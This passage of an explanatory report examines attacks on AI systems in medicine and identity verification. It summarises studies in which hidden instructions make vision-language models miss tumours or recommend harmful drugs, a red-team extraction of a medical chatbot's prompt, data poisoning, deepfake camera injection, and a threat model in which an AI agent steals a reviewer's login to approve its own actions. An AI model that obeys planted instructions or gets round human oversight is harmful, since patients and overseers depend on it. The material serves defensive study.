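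Explanations are supposed to make AI advice easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 American radiologists, divided into four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

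When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its ranked list of five diagnoses gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. The rate was 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw a single diagnosis and 30 per cent for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The list misled radiologists more often even though it included the correct diagnosis further down in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five options seems complete and so discourages doctors from thinking of others.

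These percentages come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong on seven cases with the ranked list, five with the single diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning, so each group saw a different set of mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but GPT-4 was also most accurate in that format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The experiment gives good reason to be wary of ranked lists, but weaker reason to trust step-by-step reasoning as a safeguard.

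The correctness of the explanation had only a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. They also rated the explanation formats about equally helpful, so asking reviewers which format they find useful is a poor way to choose one. An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Many are approximations that a separate method computes afterwards, and Sánchez notes that small changes to the input can alter them. Liu and colleagues report that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

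Inexperienced reviewers are more likely to accept wrong advice, as the mammogram experiment showed, and Liu and colleagues report more false agreement among junior staff and non-specialists. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with misleading advice wrong. Experienced reviewers may also lose skill if they leave most of the work to the model.

### Evidence that people resist the machine

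If people copied AI advice automatically, their work should show traces of it. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote a report for the specialist, including a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The researchers trained a program to distinguish notes by specialists who had received these reports from notes by those who had not. The program did little better than chance, and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly either.

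Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, because a doctor can accept a suggested diagnosis and still write the note in her own words. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers chose specifically to prevent copying, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. The trial also included no deliberately wrong reports, so it did not test whether the specialists would reject one. It does support the narrower point that the way advice reaches a professional can prevent wholesale copying while still saving time. Consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own.

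People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm had performed better, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. Something similar may have happened in a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

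Aversion offers little protection against an attack because it depends on people noticing mistakes, and a planted backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact. An attacker can also exploit aversion, as in the false-alarm attacks that Comiter describes.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

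This finding undermines the common assumption that a human check can only add safety, because reviewers also overturn correct answers. It also gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch attacks, even though a successful attack makes the model worse than the reviewer on that case. The meta-analysis compared people and AI on whole tasks, and someone who is generally better at a task has a reason to trust her own judgement. An attack can make a generally superior model fail on one input without giving the reviewer a reason to trust her own judgement over the model's.

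### When the model and the reviewer both fail

The mammogram results give a rough idea of how much a distracted or deferential reviewer increases an organisation's risk. If an attacker has already reached the model and fools it 90 per cent of the time, a reader who catches 79.7 per cent of the model's errors lets 18 per cent of attempts succeed (0.90 × 0.203). A reader who catches only 19.8 per cent lets 72 per cent succeed (0.90 × 0.802). For a very experienced reader, who rated 45.5 per cent of the misleading cases correctly, the figure is 49 per cent (0.90 × 0.545).

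To bring the attack's success rate back down from 72 per cent to 18 without improving the reader, the organisation would have to make the model robust enough that the attack fooled it only 23 per cent of the time. The organisation also gets fewer warnings, because the second reader exposes the attack in only 18 per cent of attempts, compared with 72 per cent (0.90 × 0.797) for the first. With the second reader, an attacker can expect to succeed several times before anyone becomes suspicious.

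These results depend on several assumptions:

- The figure of 79.7 per cent is a fair stand-in for an unbiased reader. Dratsch and colleagues measured it when the suggestions were correct, and an unaided reader might do worse.
- Reviewers catch attacks as often as they caught the experiment's wrong suggestions. An altered image that looks normal to a person could be easier to catch, while a forged document designed to deceive both model and reviewer could be harder.
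- Every wrong rating lets the attack succeed. In practice, a mammogram rated one category too low may still lead to further tests.
- The reviewer sees every case. Under approval by exception, the attack succeeds more often.

The eye-tracking study provides a better baseline for attacks that hide something, because its readers also worked without AI. Suppose an attack makes the model overlook a cancer 90 per cent of the time. If the reader finds 71 per cent of such cancers, as readers did without AI, 26 per cent of attacks succeed. If the reader finds only 39 per cent, as readers did with AI, 55 per cent succeed. The increase is smaller than in the mammogram calculation, but the attack still succeeds about twice as often. Both calculations use averages from small experiments, so they are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting losses at a particular hospital.

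### The reviewer as a target

The experiments tested honest reviewers whom nobody was trying to bribe, threaten or lock out. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that human oversight creates an attack surface of its own, because an attacker can target the reviewer as well. The European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a central requirement for high-risk systems. The paper's lead authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

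They used threat modelling, a standard way of examining software for weaknesses before attackers do. They diagrammed how information passes between users, the AI system, the reviewer, the reviewer's software and the reviewer's superiors. They then considered six types of attack: using a false identity, altering data or systems, carrying out forbidden actions that leave no reliable record, stealing information, blocking access and gaining excessive rights. For each type, they asked which of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight it would undermine.

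| Condition | What it means for the reviewer | How an attacker can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Understands the system and the consequences of intervening | Secretly changing the model's behaviour, falsifying records or disabling the software that supports the reviewer |
| Causal power | Can correct or stop the system | Cutting the reviewer's connection, or giving the AI system enough rights to override an intervention |
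| Self-control | Controls their own actions | Threatening the reviewer, or acting in their name with a stolen login |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to do the job properly | Bribing the reviewer or getting an accomplice hired |

A stolen reviewer's login is especially useful to an attacker because the records will show that a person approved the decision, so the human check will appear to have worked. An intruder with enough access could often bypass the reviewer and change the outcome directly, but a decision that nobody approved is more likely to attract attention. A bribed reviewer can mislead investigators in the same way, particularly if she can also edit the logs. Ditz and colleagues include AI agents among the possible attackers, since an agent with poorly secured tools might obtain a reviewer's login and approve its own actions.

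Some of the conditions can fail without an attacker. Fatigue weakens self-control, and poor working conditions can erode a reviewer's motivation. An attacker can make these weaknesses worse. Ditz and colleagues discuss flooding the reviewer's computer network with traffic until it stops responding. Attackers can similarly overload the reviewer by filling the review queue, as Fujiyama and Shamim's results suggest, and then submit the case that matters to them.

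The threat model describes an abstract system, and Ditz and colleagues do not estimate how often these attacks occur or how much damage they do. They recommend that organisations assess both for their own systems. The failure demonstrated in the experiments can also occur when all four conditions are met. A radiologist may understand that an AI product makes mistakes, have full authority to overrule it, be under no pressure and want to give the right answer, and still accept a wrong suggestion. An attacker who can produce a plausible wrong output may therefore not need to approach the reviewer.

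## Medicine: diagnosis, prescribing and payment

Doctors and insurers now use AI to read scans, sort patients by urgency, suggest treatments, renew prescriptions and assess claims for payment. Image reading is the most established use. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that contain AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 84 per cent of participating American health insurers reported using AI or machine learning.

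Nearly all the evidence of attacks on medical models comes from researchers using test data or test accounts. Payment is a partial exception, because the way people in the health system describe a case already affects how much they earn.

### Fewer readings in breast screening

The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with about 106,000 women. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with the highest score and one read the rest, guided by the model's marks. According to earlier reports from the trial, screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and required 44 per cent fewer readings.

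Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the results established that the AI arrangement was no worse. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

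Nobody in the trial tried to deceive the model, so these figures describe ordinary cases. An attacker whose alteration lowers a case's risk score also leaves it with one reader instead of two. That reader sees the low score and may search less carefully because of it.

### Forged scans and hidden instructions

An attacker can change the anatomy shown in a scan, or leave it intact and mislead only the diagnostic model. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues trained a model to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them, then showed the altered scans to three radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94 per cent of those with tumours removed. After the researchers told them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the scans with added tumours and 87 per cent of those with tumours removed.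 The altered scans also deceived a lung-screening model every time.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also planted a small device in its radiology network and intercepted real scans. This makes the threat more credible, though they altered no patient's diagnosis. The forged scans fooled both radiologists and a model, so replacing radiologists with a model did not create this weakness. However, a radiologist who doubts a scan can still ask for another.

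In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make four vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, overlook tumours. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and included CT scans, ultrasound, endoscopy and photographs of skin. In 594 attacks, the researchers added an instruction to overlook the tumour, either in the accompanying text or inside an image.

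| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

For GPT-4o and Reka Core, tiny or faint lettering that a person would easily overlook did about as much harm as large, clear lettering. Faint lettering was much less effective against the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, but this did not help, perhaps because the second copy read the same image and was vulnerable to the same instruction. Telling the model to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it cut the attack success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

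The tumour remains visible in all these images, so a radiologist who checks them is more likely to catch the error than with a forged scan. Even without an attack, these general-purpose models missed too many cancers to be fit to diagnose alone. The attack would not work on the specialised image classifiers used in breast screening, because they do not follow written instructions. It threatens hospitals that choose a general-purpose model because it can also read the referral letter and draft the report.

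OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their three models in this test. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) tested newer models on 18 cancer cases of the same types. Hidden instructions succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts against GPT-5, 48 per cent against Claude 4 Sonnet and 69 per cent against Claude 4.1 Opus. Clusmann and colleagues had reported 67 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests may differ in their details, but they give no sign that the problem had been solved in newer models.

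MedGemma, a model built for medicine, had the lowest rate, 38 per cent. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training improves resistance, but four models are weak evidence for that. MedGemma did badly in their other test, which altered pixels instead of adding instructions. Its weights are public, so they could mount white-box attacks, which succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Alterations prepared on separate models worked against GPT-5 in 44 per cent of cases and against Claude 4 Sonnet in 6 per cent. A hospital that chose its model by one of these tests could therefore get one that does badly on the other.

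In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to video. They gave four models 100 clips from operations and endoscopies and asked them, for example, to detect bleeding, find a forgotten sponge or judge the surgeon's skill. Then they inserted false text into the picture. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.65 to 0.24 for GPT-o4-mini-high. Text in a single frame near the end reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy to 0.39, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only to 0.73.

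The false text could make a model report bleeding that was not there or miss bleeding that was. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL was right 70 per cent of the time without the false text and 3 per cent of the time when the text claimed there was bleeding. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding. The attack made these observations wrong too, so a surgeon who read the model's reasoning would find a consistent but false account. Asking for the reasoning made Qwen more accurate under attack and GPT-o4-mini-high less accurate.

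An attacker would have to control the connection between the camera and the model to insert the text. The surgeon's own screen could then look normal, which makes the manipulation hard to notice but also leaves the surgeon with an accurate view. A surgeon who can see a vessel bleeding is unlikely to believe model output that reports no bleeding. A false sponge count is more dangerous because the team relies on the count for sponges it can no longer see. Google and OpenAI have released newer models than the ones in this study, so its percentages are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how large it is now.

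### Harmful treatment advice

Patients who ask a chatbot about treatment often have no doctor to check the answer. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three inexpensive commercial models. In half of them, they added hidden instructions to the patient's message, sometimes with invented research to support a dangerous drug. The models gave the harmful recommendation in 102 of these 108 conversations (94.4 per cent) and in four of the 108 without hidden instructions.

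The bad advice varied greatly in severity. In 45 of the manipulated conversations, the attack aimed to make the model recommend red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and it succeeded every time. Attacks succeeded in 57 of the other 63 conversations (90 per cent). The worst case was recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Two of the models did so every time, and Claude 3 Haiku always refused. Lee and colleagues then tried a refined attack with the same drug on more capable models. It succeeded in all five attempts against GPT-5, all five against Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five against Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

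That second attack relied on malicious code in the patient's browser, which changed the message before it reached the model. Such code could also rewrite the model's answer on the patient's screen. Deceiving the model still has an advantage, because its later answers can also support the harmful advice when the patient asks whether the drug is safe. In the main experiment, the harmful recommendation persisted through such follow-up questions in 69 per cent of the manipulated conversations. Lee and colleagues also point to compromised add-ons and document searches, which could feed the model false material without tampering with the patient's device.

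Poisoned training data could affect every patient who uses a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced a tiny part of a public text collection with medical falsehoods and trained language models on it. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 false articles, which a language model could write for about 5 dollars, and increased harmful output by 4.8 per cent. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. A separate program that compared their statements with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages.

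Alber and colleagues trained their own models, which were small by commercial standards. They also put the false articles directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The study still shows that a good examination score cannot rule out poisoning.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination for 0.5 per cent of patients after fine-tuning on clean examples, and for 60.2 per cent after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. The poisoned version scored 80.2 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, compared with 80.8 per cent for the clean version.

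Yang and colleagues describe the poisoned and clean models as equally capable, but on PubMedQA, a test based on research papers, the poisoned model scored 61.2 per cent and the clean one 67.7. Chance would not easily explain that gap, so a hospital that ran several tests might have noticed a problem. The attack also needed a large share of poisoned examples, and the 60.2 per cent figure comes from a model fine-tuned only on such examples. Only someone who prepares the training data, such as an employee or a supplier, is likely to have that much control over it.

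### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a New York company that runs a telehealth clinic and a public medical chatbot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the pilot was the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in decisions about prescription renewals. State and federal laws do not otherwise allow this. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the FDA signalled it would not intervene.

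The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190 for chronic conditions. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample. A group of drugs can move to phase two after 250 filled prescriptions, if the state agrees. The system only gives advice in phase one, although news reports often called it autonomous from the beginning.

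Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI, examined Doctronic's public chatbot in the same month. In *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, Mindgard reports that its testers persuaded the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, then presented invented regulatory notices as new medical knowledge. The chatbot accepted the notices, said that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, and tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin. In Axios's *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, a Mindgard executive said that Doctronic's systems were among the easiest targets of his career.

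These changes did not affect the chatbot's answers to other people but could still reach a doctor. A user who books a video consultation must first talk to the chatbot, which then writes a clinical summary for the doctor. In Mindgard's test, the summary included the tripled dose in the recommended treatment. A patient who demands a large dose of an opioid arouses suspicion, but here the request appeared to come from the AI's assessment. Doctronic also stored the summary and supplied it to the chatbot in the user's later conversations, so the false dose persisted after the original session.

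Mindgard stopped before any consultation and requested no drugs. Its test therefore showed that an outsider could access and manipulate the model, but not that a doctor would approve the result. Many doctors would question such a dose for a new patient. They might be more likely to approve a subtler change to a less notorious drug, especially since Doctronic advertised that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans 99.2 per cent of the time.

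Mindgard reported the problem on 23 January and received an automatic message two days later that the case was closed. Mindgard objected, received another such message, and published its findings on 3 March. Doctronic's fullest reply appears in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. Co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the Utah system has a different structure from the public chatbot. He said it takes the drug from the patient's records, checks the dose against outside databases and cannot renew anything not on the list. He argued that persuading a chatbot to write something does not authorise a prescription. Mindgard's founder answered that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate system existed.

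If Pavelle's description is accurate, the system defends well against the attack Mindgard demonstrated, because the drug and the dose come from sources the patient cannot write to. The same property made some of the fixed rules in Fujiyama and Shamim's study resistant to forgery. But the decision to renew also depends on whether the patient has new symptoms, is pregnant or has started another medicine, and much of that information comes from the patient. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) acknowledged that the pharmacy record the system relies on lacks laboratory results, blood-pressure trends and notes from recent visits. It added that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

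The office recommended encouraging patients to share their full records, but not requiring it. It pointed out that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review and that Utah pharmacists may already issue emergency refills from pharmacy records alone. That comparison with the old arrangement is fair, but it is less useful for judging the risk of deliberate deception, because a pharmacist who knows the patient may notice a lie that a text conversation would not reveal. The motive for lying is weak, though, when the list contains no controlled drugs. Pavelle doubted there was much of a black market for cholesterol-lowering statins.

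The state's response to Mindgard also focused on ordinary use. The Utah Office of AI Policy concluded on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That conclusion does not cover attackers, although the page also mentions hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

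In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for an immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, since a doctor has to check for side effects, new interactions and treatments that no longer work (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It later removed two drugs from the list, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

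Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, which raised agreement to 97 per cent. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and had seen the system's recommendation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent decisions would have been. The state has begun its own review.

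In the remaining 28 per cent of cases, the system referred the patient to a doctor instead of renewing the prescription. The doctors considered 31 per cent of these referrals too cautious, and the company said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would save patients trouble, but a person would see fewer cases once phase two begins. The Utah Office of AI Policy set a stricter test for Legion Health, which runs another renewal pilot. Doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of the system's first 250 decisions before the pilot can advance.

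Utah has since gone beyond renewals. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October. Patients scan their faces with a phone, and a model rates the acne and picks a treatment. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month. The drugs carry little risk, but the patient supplies all the evidence, and after the first 100 patients any review happens after the prescription has been sent.

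### Payment and the motive to game a model

Billing offers a more ordinary motive for attacking medical AI than the desire to harm or extort that attacks on diagnosis require. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made this argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019). They expected insurers to use models to decide which treatments to pay for, and doctors and hospitals would then profit from inputs that produce the answer they want. In one of their hypothetical examples, a slight change to an image of a harmless mole makes a model classify it as malignant, which could justify an operation. In another, choosing different billing codes for a similar set of conditions turns a refusal into an approval.

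The second example requires no tampering with data. Medical coding leaves room for judgement, and hospitals already employed specialists to find the most favourable honest description. Finlayson and colleagues saw a continuous range from such choices to outright fraud. An insurer cannot easily tell where fraud begins, because the person who treats the patient also writes the evidence for the claim.

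Both sides have since automated much of this work. Many doctors now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that insurers and regulators worry about higher bills, because the notes list more diagnoses and describe more complex care. Bills could rise without any gaming, since a scribe may record work that a hurried doctor used to leave out.

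ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account. The software reportedly compared diagnoses with a list of approved procedures, so it was closer to a fixed rule than to a model. Also in 2023, families of patients sued another insurer, UnitedHealth, over an algorithm that predicts how long people need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used it to end payment too early. UnitedHealth said it did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions.

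In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. The companies earn a share of the money that refusals save, but clinicians must make the final decision to refuse. The incentive differs from the one Finlayson and colleagues described because the company that operates the model can gain from a wrong answer.

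These disputes affect actual payments and patients, but they involve coding and refusals rather than altered pixels or hidden instructions. The two kinds of manipulation may become harder to separate. Each claim tests the insurer's system, and the hospital learns whether the insurer pays or refuses. Black-box attacks often need fewer than 1,000 such responses, and a large hospital submits far more claims than that. If the hospital's software learns from past payments which wording succeeds, it can find weak points in the insurer's model without anyone intending an attack. To distinguish this from better record-keeping, an auditor would have to compare the note with a recording of the consultation or with the patient's condition, because the note would support the claim in either case.

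## Identity verification: faces, voices and documents

A bank that opens accounts through an app never meets applicants and checks their identity using pictures sent from phones they control. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, classify a check as remote when the organisation controls neither the place nor the device.

### The five stages of a remote check

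In a typical remote check, the applicant first photographs a passport or identity card. Software then tests whether the document is authentic by looking for signs of editing and comparing the printed details with the barcode or machine-readable lines. It may also look the details up in official records. The applicant also takes a selfie or short video, and a model compares it with the photograph on the document. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Passive checks only analyse the picture, while active ones require the applicant to do something, such as turn their head. Finally, software combines the results and accepts the applicant, rejects them or refers the case to an employee.

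Each stage proves less than it seems to. A face match shows that the applicant looks like the photograph on the document, which is little evidence of identity if the applicant forged the document. A liveness check shows that a live person is present, but not who that person is.

A clerk who inspects an identity document in person can check more than a phone picture shows. NIST requires staff who inspect documents to learn how raised letters, microprinting and holograms should look, and which features they need to touch. When staff take a face picture or fingerprint on site, they must also look for unnatural materials, such as part of a mask. A phone picture cannot convey how a card feels, and it shows only as much of a hologram as the applicant chooses.

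The clerk may also notice that a customer is frightened or is being told what to say, and may ask why he is moving so much money. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing resident named Li, who received a call in June 2021 from someone claiming to be a police officer. To prove that she had not laundered money, she followed instructions to move savings to a newly opened account. Fraudsters took 430,000 yuan (about 60,000 dollars) within minutes, although a face check was supposed to protect the transfer.

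Clerks are not especially good at matching faces. In a 2014 test by White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. NIST allows face-matching software one false match in 10,000. The comparison favours the software, because White and colleagues chose photographs of people who looked alike, while developers usually measure false matches on unrelated people. Even so, a thief who vaguely resembles the owner of a stolen passport is probably less likely to fool software than a clerk. The software loses this advantage if the thief can show it a picture of the owner.

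### Where each attack gets through

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Stage it defeats | Why other stages may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | A photograph, screen or mask in front of the camera | Liveness check | The fake shows the right face |
| Camera injection attack | False video in place of the camera's signal | Liveness check, and document capture if the document images are false too | The video shows the right face |
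| Morphed photograph | A blend of two faces, on a genuine passport | Face match | The passport is genuine and its user is a living person |
| Synthetic document | A forged or computer-generated document | Document authenticity | The photograph can show the attacker's own face |
| Cloned voice | Speech generated from recordings of the victim | Voice match, where a bank uses one | The caller may know the victim's personal details |

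A presentation or camera injection attack can succeed even when the face-matching model works correctly. The fake shows the face on the document, so a more accurate model would accept it too. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, therefore lists the subversion of identity checks separately from adversarial examples.

### Attacks accepted and genuine users rejected

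Testers measure a liveness check by two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine users that it rejects. Most checks produce a score, and an organisation can require a higher score, which stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users.

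Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for accounts, 5,000 of them impostors, and the identity check accepts 5 per cent of impostors and rejects 1 per cent of genuine applicants. It lets 250 impostors through and flags the other 4,750. It also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 genuine applicants, so 68 per cent of the 14,700 people flagged are genuine. An employee who reviews these cases will find that most of the alarms are false, which encourages her to approve people without checking them carefully. The 250 successful impostors are among 985,300 accepted applicants, so an auditor who picked accounts at random would have to examine about 3,900 to find one.

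Repeated attempts let many more impostors through. An impostor with a 5 per cent chance on each try has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If all 5,000 impostors tried ten times, about 2,000 would get through. Real attempts are not fully independent. A mask that fails once may fail every time, but an impostor can also learn from a failure and change the lighting or the mask. In 2017, a BBC reporter's twin brother got past HSBC's voice check by imitating him, succeeding on the eighth attempt.

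NIST's guidelines require remote identity checks to accept fewer than 7 per cent of presentation attacks. At a 7 per cent acceptance rate, an impostor who made ten independent attempts would have a 52 per cent chance of being accepted at least once. The limit therefore offers much less protection if an organisation cannot recognise when the same person tries again.

### Fakes in front of the camera

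A single error rate can hide large differences between kinds of fake. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. Several developers' algorithms were good at detecting printed photographs, replayed images and flexible silicone masks, but other fakes caused high error rates in every algorithm. An attacker who knows which fakes those are can choose one of them.

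All the fakes in the test had been publicly described, so developers could have prepared for them, and an unfamiliar fake might fool the software more often. But the test may understate what a complete product can do, because it covered only software that analyses ordinary pictures and left out active checks, infrared light and 3D cameras.

The US Department of Homeland Security later tested 21 liveness products. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, one passive product accepted no attacks and stayed within the 3 per cent limit for rejecting genuine users on two Android phones, but not on an iPhone. One other passive product stopped every attack but exceeded that limit on all three phones. The published results did not name suppliers. The first product's supplier identified itself, but suppliers with poor results have little reason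 to do so.

Paravision, which sells a passive product, reports that some active systems in the department's 2025 test made more errors with older users.

### False video that bypasses the camera

A camera injection attack replaces the camera's signal with a false video before it reaches the identity check. The applicant's phone or computer delivers the video as though the camera had just recorded it.

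Even a good liveness check may not stop an injected video. A passive check looks for traces that a fake leaves when a camera films it, such as reflections from a screen, the edge of a sheet of paper or the texture of silicone. An injected video contains none of these, because nobody filmed a screen or a mask. It may even be an old recording of the victim's real face. An active check, which asks the user to follow instructions, makes a fixed recording less useful, but face-swapping software can put the victim's face on an attacker who follows the instructions live. To stop the attack, the bank has to establish that the pictures came from a real camera during the session, and the pictures alone may contain no evidence of that.

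Prosecutors in Shanghai described such an attack in a case that a Chinese newspaper reported in March 2021. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* recounts that a group bought personal data and high-resolution photographs on the black market, then animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. The phone's camera never started, and a government-run identity system received the prepared video instead. One suspect said, "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera". The group's shell company then issued false tax invoices with a face value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), though the state's loss may have been different. The prosecutors said two of the suspects had been operating since 2018, so the fraud did not depend on today's image generators.

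Later cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, video or sound that software has generated or altered. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said that fraudsters had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts, and that deepfakes had tricked face recognition at least 20 times. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), a machine-written summary in a public collection of AI incidents, describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's face check and into 23 accounts, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. He stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 per victim, so getting past the face check alone did not give him access to large sums.

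NIST considers every form of remote check vulnerable to injection in some way, including video calls with an employee. It says liveness checks make injection harder, since the false video must also pass them, but cannot deal with every case. Providers must therefore look for signs that the video does not come from a real camera, such as software that imitates a camera or a phone. NIST also recommends authenticating the camera or the device itself. Detection is difficult because some of the evidence comes from the attacker's own device, which the attacker can alter to hide the attack.

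### One passport photograph for two people

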